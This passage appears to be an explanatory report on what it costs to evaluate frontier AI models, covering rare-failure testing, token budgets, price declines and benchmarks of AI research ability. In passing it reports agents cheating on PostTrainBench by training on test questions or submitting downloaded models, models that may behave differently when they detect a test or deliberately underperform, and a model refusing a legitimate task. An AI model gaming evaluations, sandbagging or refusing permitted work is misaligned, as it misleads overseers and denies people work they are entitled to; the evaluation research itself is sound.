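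A second scaffold added more than these repeats did. Claude Opus 5 proved 211 of the 341 statements with the benchmark's standard scaffold, 218 with Claude Code, Anthropic's own software for coding agents, and 231 with at least one of the two. If the purpose is to find out whether a model can do something at all, a tester with money for two runs may learn more by changing the scaffold than by repeating the run.

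Repeats become expensive when the question is how often a model does something rare and harmful, such as deleting a user's files or deceiving its operator. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run. It then gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate above p at 95% confidence, the tester needs enough clean runs that a model with that failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

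- (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05
- n ≥ ln 20 ÷ −ln(1 − p), or about 3/p when p is small

For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes 30,000 clean runs. The table gives the cost at three prices per run: $5 for a short agent attempt, $41 for the average attempt in AutoformBench, and $168 for a long attempt, which would fit within AutoformBench's $200 limit.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | At $5 each | At $41 each | At $168 each |
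|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $1,500 | $12,300 | $50,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $15,000 | $123,000 | $504,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $150,000 | $1.2 million | $5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $15 million | $123 million | $504 million |

The last figure is roughly the cost of Grok 4's final training run. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high for a widely used model, since an agent product that handles 10 million tasks a day would fail ten times a day.

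Tests of ability look cheap by the same formula. If a model can carry out a dangerous task on one attempt in ten, about 30 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Those attempts cost about $5,000 in total, even at $168 each. An overseer can therefore afford to test for many dangerous abilities, but proving that a model almost never misbehaves could take up a large part of the overseer's budget.

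The table assumes that no run fails. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4.7/p runs to support the same claim, or 47,000 for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If the grader misses half of the failures, the number of runs needed doubles. If it raises a false alarm once in 1,000 runs, people have to read about 30 transcripts to clear a series of 30,000.

The runs also have to resemble real use, which is a harder problem. Running one task thirty thousand times measures the failure rate on that task, but it reveals little about other tasks or about how a model that detects tests behaves when it isn't being tested.

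Testers can reduce the number of runs by focusing on situations where failure is more likely. If a model fails once in 10,000 ordinary tasks but once in 100 when given a tight deadline, 300 runs with tight deadlines are about as likely to reveal a failure as 30,000 ordinary ones. To estimate the ordinary failure rate from those runs, testers have to know how much the chosen situations raise it, which is hard to establish for a failure nobody has yet seen.

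### Testing during development

Developers also test models while they are still training them. The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia models so that others could study how training works, and it saved 154 versions of each model along the way. A researcher who wants to follow how an ability develops has to test all 154, which can cost more than training the model.

Under the earlier formula, if a tester uses T tokens on each of V versions of a model trained on D tokens, testing takes V × T/(3D) times as much computation as pretraining. With 154 versions and D at 300 billion, roughly Pythia's scale, testing takes as much computation as pretraining when it uses 5.8 billion tokens per version. If testing uses the chips a tenth as efficiently as training, it takes as much chip time as pretraining at only 580 million tokens per version, and a large collection of question sets can use that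 many.

With 20 trillion training tokens, the corresponding figures are 390 billion and 39 billion tokens per version. Model size cancels out of the calculation, so frontier models differ here because their developers train them on far more text. Running the Intelligence Index on 154 versions at $16,700 each would cost $2.6 million, about 0.5% of the cost of Grok 4's final run, and matching that run's cost would take about 30,000 versions. A developer also has little reason to run the full set on every version, because small question sets can track progress during pretraining, and a model without post-training is usually a poor agent.

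The Pythia problem can return after pretraining, when a developer makes many cheap versions of one expensive model. If the post-training for a new version costs $1 million, running the index on it would add about 2% to that cost, but ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at $168 a run would cost five times as much as the post-training.

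## How much computing an agent is given during a test

Before an agent starts a task, the tester sets a token budget, which limits how many tokens the agent may read and write during the attempt. The computing the agent uses while it works is called test-time compute. The budget affects both the result of the test and its cost.

### Why a fixed budget gives only a lower bound

Suppose an agent has 2.5 million tokens to break into a test server. If it gets in, the tester knows the model can do it. If the tokens run out first, the tester can't tell whether the agent was stuck or close to success. So a score at one budget is a lower bound on what the model could score with more. To find out how much higher the score could go, the tester has to raise the budget and see whether the score keeps rising.

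This assumes that one correct answer is enough. Extra work can also make answers worse. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it, so their last answers scored lower than their best ones. A test for dangerous abilities should usually count the best answer, since an attacker who can recognise a working exploit needs only one.

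### What the UK AI Security Institute measured

McFadyen and colleagues did their study at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with computing budgets far larger than usual. Every model used the same simple scaffold and made ten attempts at each task. In five of the attempts, the software told the agent whether each answer was right, while in the rest it confirmed only that it had saved the answer.

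The scaffold let agents work for a long time. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary. An agent could submit up to 999 answers, but the software ended the attempt after three equivalent answers in a row.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens per attempt) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
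| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (work in a code terminal) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets are already large. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%, according to AISI's summary of its work on budgets, *More compute, more capability*.

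Larger token budgets helped more on cybersecurity tasks. AISI tested ten models on 71 short hacking tasks, allowing up to 50 million tokens per attempt. In each task, the agent must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. About 8% of the tasks, or roughly six, were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. At 50 million, all ten models were still improving by more than one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, so even this limit was too low to show their full ability. AISI adds that the latest models scored even higher with budgets above 100 million.

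AISI also uses these results to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Testing only at the smaller budget would therefore have understated the length of task these models could reliably complete.

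Newer models gained more from the extra tokens. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours over the same range. Among models released over the past year, time horizons grew about 60% faster when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every five months at the smaller budget, they would double about every three months at the larger one. An overseer that keeps its token budget fixed, perhaps to keep results comparable from year to year, will therefore underestimate both the newest models and the speed of progress.

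To see where these gains came from, McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models task by task. Newer models solved harder tasks, and on most benchmarks they also succeeded more consistently on tasks they could solve. They needed fewer output tokens per solution on four of the six benchmarks, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set.

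### One long attempt or many short ones

A tester with 50 million tokens can use them all on one attempt or divide them among ten attempts of 5 million. In one long attempt, the agent keeps the files it has written and the passwords it has found, and it can go back and fix mistakes. Each separate attempt starts without that earlier work, but the agent may choose a better approach. Ten attempts with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success. If the task needs more than 5 million tokens, though, all ten will fail.

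McFadyen and colleagues calculated what would have happened had they split each benchmark's largest budget into ten.

| Benchmark | Success with one long attempt | Success with ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten became better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
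| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

Ten short attempts helped most on the two question sets, where the agent has no files or tools and so loses little by starting again. The figures count a task as solved if any of the ten attempts solved it. That is fair for hacking, where an exploit either works or doesn't, but too generous for medical advice, because a user with ten different answers doesn't know which to trust.

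Newer models benefited less from splitting one long attempt into several short ones. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Short attempts are convenient because they can all run at the same time, but a test designed around them may increasingly miss what the latest models can do.

Long attempts also have diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures this for four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It compares an agent's solutions at different budgets using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Independent attempts give an exact baseline. The best of ten times as many attempts has ten-to-one odds of beating the best of the smaller group, so each tenfold increase in budget adds 400 points.

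The agents kept improving over the whole range of budgets, but beyond a certain budget they gained no faster than this yardstick. Past that point, giving an agent more tokens to continue an attempt helps no more than spending them on fresh attempts, even though the agent can learn from its earlier work. A tester who could find that point on a sample of tasks would know roughly how long to make each attempt before starting another. The point probably differs between tasks and moves as models improve, so the tester would have to find it again for each new generation of models.

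### How the budget grows with the length of the task

An overseer would like to know in advance how many tokens a task needs. AISI compared the time a skilled person takes with the fewest tokens that any agent used to solve the same task, for 78 of its hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The relationship follows a power law:

- tokens needed ≈ a × (human time)ᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

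A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if b = 1, and 1.6 times as many if b = 0.7. In a footnote, AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task, but these don't fit the exponent. The table below gives token counts for other task lengths, assuming that a one-hour task takes 1 million tokens.

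| Human time | AISI's round figure | With b = 0.7 | With b = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | thousands | 57,000 | 17,000 |
| 1 hour | millions | 1 million | 1 million |
| 40-hour week | billions | 13 million | 40 million |

The round figures rise about a thousandfold from a minute's work to an hour's, and again from an hour's to a week's, which would require an exponent (b) of 1.7 to 1.9. Starting from a higher figure for an hour's work doesn't solve the problem. Even with b = 1, a week's work would reach 1 billion tokens only if an hour's work took 25 million and a minute's work took over 400,000.

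One of AISI's own examples supports the lower figures. In *The Last Ones*, a simulated network, the agent must complete a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. That is 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work, close to the table's last column.

The exponent may still be too low for planning a test. It is based on the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens at each task, and it excludes tasks that no agent solved, which might have needed far more. The time horizons imply a higher exponent because they require success 80% of the time. A 20-fold increase in budget lengthened the time horizon only sevenfold, which gives an exponent of about 1.5. If that continued, reliable success on a 40-hour task would take about 250 million tokens per attempt. This is a rough extrapolation from two points, but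 it suggests that completing long tasks reliably takes many more tokens than completing them once.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) provides an independent check, based on 3,840 attempts at 50 problems by 26 combinations of model and settings. Project Euler is a website of mathematical programming problems that records how quickly people solve them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that machines' search time grows much faster than people's as problems get harder, which would mean an exponent above 1. The exponent was below 1 for 20 of the 25 combinations Holmes and Schmitt could analyse, and between 0.47 and 0.81 for four of the strongest models.

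Holmes and Schmitt divided all the tokens a model generated on a problem, including those in failed attempts, by its number of correct answers. Counting failed attempts matters because a typical one used about 2.5 times as many tokens as a typical successful one. But they kept only problems that a model solved at least half the time. GPT-5.4's exponent rose from 0.64 to 0.75 when they lowered that threshold to a quarter of the time, and fell to 0.51 when they raised it to three quarters. Including the harder problems they excluded would therefore probably have raised the exponent further.

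Agents already use up to 1 billion tokens on the longest tasks. AISI cites Epoch AI's MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. With that many tokens, a recent model made progress on work that would take an engineer weeks.

### What larger budgets cost

A large set of tests might have 500 tasks, with 10 attempts at each. With a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, the tests use at most 250 billion tokens. Dividing that by 3D, with D at 20 trillion training tokens as before, gives about 0.4% of the pretraining computation. With 1 billion tokens per attempt, the share rises to about 8%.

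The dollar costs below again use Claude Fable 5.2's prices per million tokens ($8 for input, $0.20 for cached input and $40 for output). They assume that 1% of the tokens are output, about the share in Artificial Analysis's test of this model, and that every attempt uses its whole budget.

| Budget per attempt | Total tokens | Share of pretraining computation | Cost without caching | Cost with 90% of input cached |
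|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 12.5 billion | 0.02% | $104,000 | $17,000 |
| 50 million | 250 billion | 0.4% | $2.1 million | $343,000 |
| 1 billion | 5 trillion | 8% | $42 million | $6.9 million |

Caching cuts the bill to about a sixth, and the saving could be larger for long attempts. An agent resends its history at every step, so if each step adds the same amount of text, only 2/(n + 1) of the total input after n steps is new. After 100 steps, that is about 2%. The rest can come from the cache if the stored results are still there when the next step arrives.

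Caching also reduces the test's share of computation. If 90% of the tokens came from a cache and needed no computing, the test would use 0.8% as much computation as pretraining, down from 8%. In practice, the saving is smaller because the model still has to relate each new token to the stored ones. Applying the tenfold penalty for generating text assumed earlier to the 0.8% would bring the test back to about 8% of pretraining's chip time. With caching, the billion-token test costs 1.4% as much as Grok 4's $500 million final training run.

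Real tests use less computing than these maximums because agents stop when they succeed or get stuck. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment, the budgets allowed about 55 billion tokens per model, or 0.09% of the assumed pretraining computation. On three of the five benchmarks, at least 92% of the unsuccessful attempts ended because the agent kept repeating itself, and only a few exhausted their budget. On Terminal-Bench, more than a third of the unsuccessful attempts exhausted their budget.

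### What falling prices imply

The case for paying to see expensive abilities early depends on how quickly they get cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated this for Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, by tracking the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

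At that rate, an evaluator that spends 13 times a typical attacker's budget sees what the attacker will be able to afford a year from now. Seeing y years ahead costs 13ʸ times the attacker's budget, or 169 times for two years.

Spending 13 times more may not be enough for a brand-new ability. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily in between, costs fall about 37-fold in the first year, and spending 13 times more gives about eight months' warning. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in separate data on science questions, where the price of reaching scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year and the price for the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

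Other measurements show prices falling much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for model quality, prices fell by about half each year over 2025 and 2026. At that rate, spending 13 times more on a test would show what the original budget would buy three and a half years later. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer models used more tokens, which offset the lower price per token.

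The lowest cost of reaching a given ability matters more to an overseer than what the average customer pays, because an attacker can choose the cheapest option. This favours Roodman and Bye's figure. However, their benchmarks consist of questions and games, and the cost of long hacking or research tasks may not fall at the same rate. A factor of 13 is a reasonable guess for one year's warning, but the evidence for agent tasks is weak.

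In May 2025, estimates of the yearly fall in prices ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. That month, Cottier estimated in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough and timely testing would cost "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". That budget would cover several runs of the 500-task set at 50 million tokens with caching, but a single run at 1 billion tokens could use all of it.

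### A discovery that a cheap test would probably have missed

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, and was designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described how Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public, found a much faster attack. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

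The attack took about 60 hours to find, develop and check, and cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. The one researcher who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several agents worked in parallel and exchanged messages. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work.

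In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) played down the immediate danger because nobody had deployed HAWK and the attack still takes exponential time, so longer keys would in theory restore HAWK's security. But he was concerned that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. It combined well-known tools that experts could have combined themselves, and other systems may have similar weaknesses.

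The $100,000 is 500 times AutoformBench's limit per attempt and nearly 1,500 times the cost of a 50-million-token attempt in the table above. Nobody has published how often the model would have found the attack on a smaller budget, so a cheaper run might have succeeded. But a single agent with a small budget could easily have stopped where the first one did, and a tester would then have recorded that the model couldn't break HAWK. If costs fall 13-fold a year, the same discovery will cost about $7,700 in July 2027 and $600 a year later.

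Anthropic's second result shows that a larger budget alone may not be enough. Anthropic asked the same model to improve the best attacks on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. In the first runs, the model gave up and declared the problem too hard. A researcher then told it that models tend not to try because they think the task is impossible. The model rewrote its own scaffold to look for new ideas and, after several more prompts, found an attack on a version with 7 of the 10 rounds that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. This also cost about $100,000 and took 1 billion output tokens. A curve plotted from the first runs would have been flat, and a tester could have wrongly concluded that the model had reached its limit.

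Both searches cost far less than training. The $100,000 is one five-thousandth of the cost of Grok 4's final run. However, Anthropic aimed each search at a single target, and the figure covers searches that succeeded. Anthropic also found only limited improvements on several other algorithms. An overseer doesn't know in advance where a model will succeed, so it may need to run many searches, and 500 of this size would cost $50 million, a tenth of the cost of Grok 4's run.

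### When an evaluator can stop

The simplest rule is to stop raising the budget when the score no longer improves. McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as nearly flat when the score rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. On HealthBench, all six models reached that point within the usual 16,000 tokens, so giving a single attempt millions more would waste money. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit, which would explain why they help little on HealthBench's medical questions.

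The rule works less well for the tests an overseer cares about most. Hacking scores were still rising at 50 million tokens, and the AES runs seemed bound to fail until someone changed the prompt. A tester should therefore try at least a different prompt or scaffold before accepting a flat curve as the model's limit. A threshold in percentage points can also hide important successes. In a set of 500 tasks, one point is five tasks, and any one of them could be the first successful attack of its kind.

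A second rule bases the test budget on how much a likely attacker could spend. If a criminal group could spend $10,000 on an attack and the overseer wants a year's warning, the overseer should test with up to about $130,000, using Epoch AI's 13-fold rate. That would have been enough for HAWK. For a government that could spend $10 million, the same rule gives $130 million for a single target, which no testing body is likely to pay. The overseer would then have to rely on extrapolation or on what the developer has found with its own computing.

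METR's "expenditure horizon", proposed in July 2026, suggests another stopping point. It is the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as people with the same budget. Beyond it, an attacker would get further by hiring experts, so the model adds less to the danger. This limit is sensible for attackers who can hire freely. But many can't, because experts may refuse or report them, and a model worse than an expert could still help them a lot. The measure also gives no stopping point once agents outperform people at every budget.

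A tester can save money by starting every task with a small budget and raising it only where the agent fails. Suppose the agent solves half of the 500 tasks within 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the tester then gives the other half 50 million. With 90% of the input cached, the test would cost about $188,000, compared with $343,000 if every task got the full budget. The saving is modest because most of the money is spent on the hard tasks.

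Predicting large-budget results from small-budget runs would save far more. AISI is developing methods for this but still lists whether it is possible as an open question. Predictions would be least reliable for an ability that appears suddenly as the budget grows, since small-budget runs would show no successes to extrapolate from.

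## Tests in which the model must train other models

In the tests described so far, the tester pays mainly for tokens. Testing whether a model can do AI research also means paying for chips, because the agent has to train other models to find out whether its ideas work. A token budget doesn't limit the cost of those chips, since an agent can write a training script in a few thousand tokens and then run it on a chip for ten hours.

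An overseer can't easily skip these tests, because a model that does AI research well could speed up the development of its successors, possibly until they arrive faster than anyone can test them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) cites the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all of which track this ability. If any kind of evaluation has to cost nearly as much as training, it is probably this one.

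### The designs of 2024 and 2025

In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) gave agents 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The agent had 24 hours and one Nvidia A10, a modest data-centre chip, for each competition, so one attempt at all 75 took up to 1,800 chip-hours. At $1.50 an hour, 1,800 chip-hours cost $2,700, and o1-preview's tokens cost about the same. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the total at roughly $5,500.

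Agents at the time made little use of the chips. GPT-4o earned a medal in 9.1% of the competitions with no A10 chip, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, differences within the margin of error. Chan and colleagues read several transcripts from the two-chip runs and found no attempt to use the second chip.

METR's RE-Bench, described earlier, gives agents one to six H100s (Nvidia's standard training chip at the time) for up to 8 hours on each of its seven tasks. Running all seven tasks once takes between 56 and 336 H100-hours, which costs $140 to $840 at $2.50 per H100-hour, excluding the cost of tokens.

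For PaperBench, the replication test mentioned earlier, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) chose 20 machine-learning papers and gave agents 12 hours and one A10 GPU for each. At the prices per paper given earlier, a pass costs about $9,500, nearly all of it for tokens and only about $360 for the GPUs. The agents' reproduction scripts ran for 5.5 minutes on average, so they can't have done much training. Starace and colleagues also made a version that grades the code without running it, which costs about $4,200. But o1's scores on the code-only version correlated at only 0.48 with its scores on the full one, so reading an agent's code is a poor substitute for running its experiments.

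Even the most expensive of these three tests costs about 1/50,000 as much as Grok 4's final training run.

### The tests of 2026

Newer agents do train models. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents post-train four small open models for seven benchmarks, one benchmark at a time, with 10 hours on one H100 for each of the 28 combinations. A pass through all 28 cost up to $840 for the chips and from under $35 to about $910 for the tokens, depending on the agent. The best agent's models scored 23.2% on average, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions. Agents sometimes beat the developers on single skills. One agent got Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own version scored 67%.

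Because chip time is fixed, the test also measures how well a model plans. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 spent nearly six of its ten hours on a training job that was too long to finish, then restarted with a tenth of the data. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a finished model they had downloaded, so the tester also has to check how each agent got its result.

Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to measure research judgement separately from coding skill. The model being tested describes an experiment but doesn't write the code for it. A second agent (always Claude Opus 4.8) carries out the experiment on one H100 and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. Each run ends after 40 H100-hours or five days. The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning existing models. The task details are secret so that developers can't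 train on them.

Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent, at least two on each task. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline, and Jaffe and Sherburn scored models by how efficiently they used experiments:

- compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needed to reach a score ÷ chip-hours the model needed to reach it

The expert and the model are compared at the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert used all 40 hours to reach a score that the model passed after 20 hours, the multiplier is 2. An early model may never reach any score the expert got, so it is compared with GPT-4 instead and the result is converted.

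The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, has a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. Models have therefore become much faster at reaching a good result, but the quality of their final results shows no such acceleration. Opus 5.5's final results were only 14% better than the experts', measured from a deliberately naive solution. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did the experts' submissions.

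A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including $100 for the H100, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123. Running all eight tasks six times, as the study did for most models, would cost about $13,500. The 24 expert attempts cost about $219,000, but testers can reuse them for every new model. Cutting every run off at 10 hours would save money and leave the ranking of models almost unchanged. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, so an overseer would want a version of the model without such refusals.

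| Test | Chip-hours per pass | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench, 2024 | 1,800 (A10) | about $5,500 |
| RE-Bench, 2024 | 56–336 (H100) | $140–$840, plus tokens |
| PaperBench, 2025 | 240 (A10) | about $9,500 |
| PostTrainBench, 2026 | 280 (H100) | up to $1,750 |
| TasteVal, 2026, one run per task | 320 (H100) | about $2,300 |

Unlike the ordinary agent benchmarks described earlier, these tests haven't become more expensive as models have improved, because their designers fix the chip time in advance. The amount varies widely. The seven tasks in *1GC-7RC* (2026) take 40 to 120 minutes each on one chip, or at most 14 chip-hours in total. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which gives agents open research problems, provides eight of Nvidia's newer H200 chips for each of the six problems that need them.

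### A benchmark that costs more than training

Testing already costs far more than training for neural networks that predict how a physical system will develop. *The Well* (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, 2024) provides 16 datasets of physics simulations, from fluid flow to exploding stars, for testing these networks. To test one architecture, or network design, researchers train it on each dataset at five different learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the parameters. Each of these 80 runs takes 12 hours on one H100 and costs about $30. The full test takes 960 H100-hours and costs about $2,400, 80 times as much as training the architecture once.

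This ratio doesn't apply to frontier language models, because The Well tests a design rather than a finished model. Each dataset needs its own trained network, so the training runs are the evaluation. A tester can use the same language model weights for mathematics questions and hacking tasks, and the developer has already paid to train them. The networks in The Well also have only 15 to 20 million parameters. Repeating its procedure with Grok 4 would take 80 final training runs and cost $40 billion, and would mostly provide information about xAI's training method.

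An overseer might still want to evaluate a training method, for example to learn whether it reliably produces honest models. Testing one finished model can't show this, so the overseer would have to train many small models and assume that large ones behave the same way. That assumption is also in question in tests of research ability.

### Whether small experiments are enough

The case for giving an overseer a developer's resources can be put in four steps:

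1. The ability that matters is improving frontier models, which are very large.
2. Findings from small training runs often fail to hold in large ones.
3. So a model's skill at small-scale research may be a poor guide to its skill at large-scale research.
4. So a faithful test needs experiments as large as the developer's own.

There is good evidence that some of the most valuable algorithmic ideas show only modest benefits in small training runs, which makes them hard to recognise before someone commits a lot of computing. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), better algorithms have made training tens of thousands of times more efficient for developers at the largest scale, but have helped those who train small models far less. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested several of the ideas that matter at large scale on a small model and found that they did nothing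 or made it slightly worse. Some abilities can't be studied in small models at all, because only models with large training budgets score better than chance on some benchmarks (*Signal and Noise*, 2025).

If step 4 is right, the cost rises quickly. The table below assumes 48 attempts, as in TasteVal, and includes only the cost of computing for experiments. The first two rows use a rental price of $2.50 per H100-hour, and the others use the $500 million estimate for Grok 4.

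| Experiments per attempt | Cost per attempt | Cost of 48 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 H100-hours | $100 | $4,800 |
| 4,000 H100-hours | $10,000 | $480,000 |
| 0.1% of Grok 4's final run | $500,000 | $24 million |
| 1% of Grok 4's final run | $5 million | $240 million |
| One run as large as Grok 4's | $500 million | $24 billion |

Only the last two rows approach or exceed the cost of training a frontier model. Developers rarely disclose how large their experiments are, but most must be far smaller than a final training run, or developers could not afford many of them. Developers rely on small experiments because these are often informative. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites researchers who accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. It adds that nobody can confirm such a prediction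 without running a larger experiment.

How well small training runs predict large ones also depends on how researchers set up the small runs. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used more than 20,000 training runs to check whether training datasets rank in the same order when tested on small models as on larger ones. The correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75 with standard learning rates and above 0.92 when the small models were trained with much lower ones.

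Agents' own discoveries have passed a modest check of this kind. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) let agents search for more efficient ways to train a small language model. Each search could use up to 100 ten-minute training runs. They then gave the collected ideas to a new search, which combined and adapted them, and trained the resulting model for an hour. It predicted unseen text better than the reference model of the same size. But training time increased only sixfold, far less than the increase needed to reach a frontier run.

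Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument. The evidence shows that particular findings from small experiments fail to carry over to large ones, but it doesn't show that research skill fails to carry over. A researcher who designs careful experiments on one chip will probably design careful ones on a thousand. But part of the skill at large scale is knowing which small-scale results to trust, and a test run entirely on one chip doesn't measure that.

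A tester could measure whether an agent's ideas still work in larger runs without paying for large experiments throughout. The agent would do its research in 40 H100-hours, as in TasteVal, and the tester would then train only its final choice, using 100 times as much computing. An agent whose choice worked only in small runs would score badly. For 48 attempts, the experiments and final runs would cost about $485,000, or 0.1% of the cost of Grok 4's final run.

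Small tests also differ from real research in ways that are cheap to fix. TasteVal gives models a clean score to aim at, which developers' researchers often don't have. Hiding the scoring method costs nothing. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four tasks, the compute multipliers of two Claude models fell by half or more, although four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into a published forecasting model, its estimate of the chance that improving research judgement alone sets off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement improves as fast in frontier research as on single-chip tasks.

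The threat from a stolen model, or from a group with a few hundred chips, is small-scale research, which an overseer can test at full size without a large run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past progress may have favoured large runs simply because developers kept building larger ones. An AI system with a fixed amount of computing might instead find methods that get more out of small runs.

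### Using the developer's own experiments

Researchers at AI developers already use AI to run large experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn cite reports on this that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026 as evidence that agents do a large amount of the research at both companies. An overseer with access to such work could see how a model performs at the scale that matters, with almost no extra computation.

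Unlike a test, observation can begin only once the developer is already using the model, and it relies on records the developer controls. Faster progress may also come from more chips or better staff rather than from the model. A legal power to require comparisons would help with this last problem. The developer could assign some projects at random to the new model and others to its predecessor, and the overseer would compare the results. This would slow some of the developer's projects, while the overseer would mainly need staff who understand the research. The comparison wouldn't catch a model that deliberately underperformed.

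Past experiments offer another cheap source of evidence. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from earlier TasteVal runs and asked them to predict the scores. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the lowest error that random variation allows. An overseer could run the same test on a developer's recent large experiments, provided the model hadn't seen the results in training. The overseer would pay only for tokens, even if the experiments had cost millions of dollars. Predicting results is only part of research, but small experiments can't test it at this scale.

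Testers can also skip experiments and ask models for their opinions. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 matched experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, while the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. The test is very cheap, but nobody ran the proposed experiments, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right.

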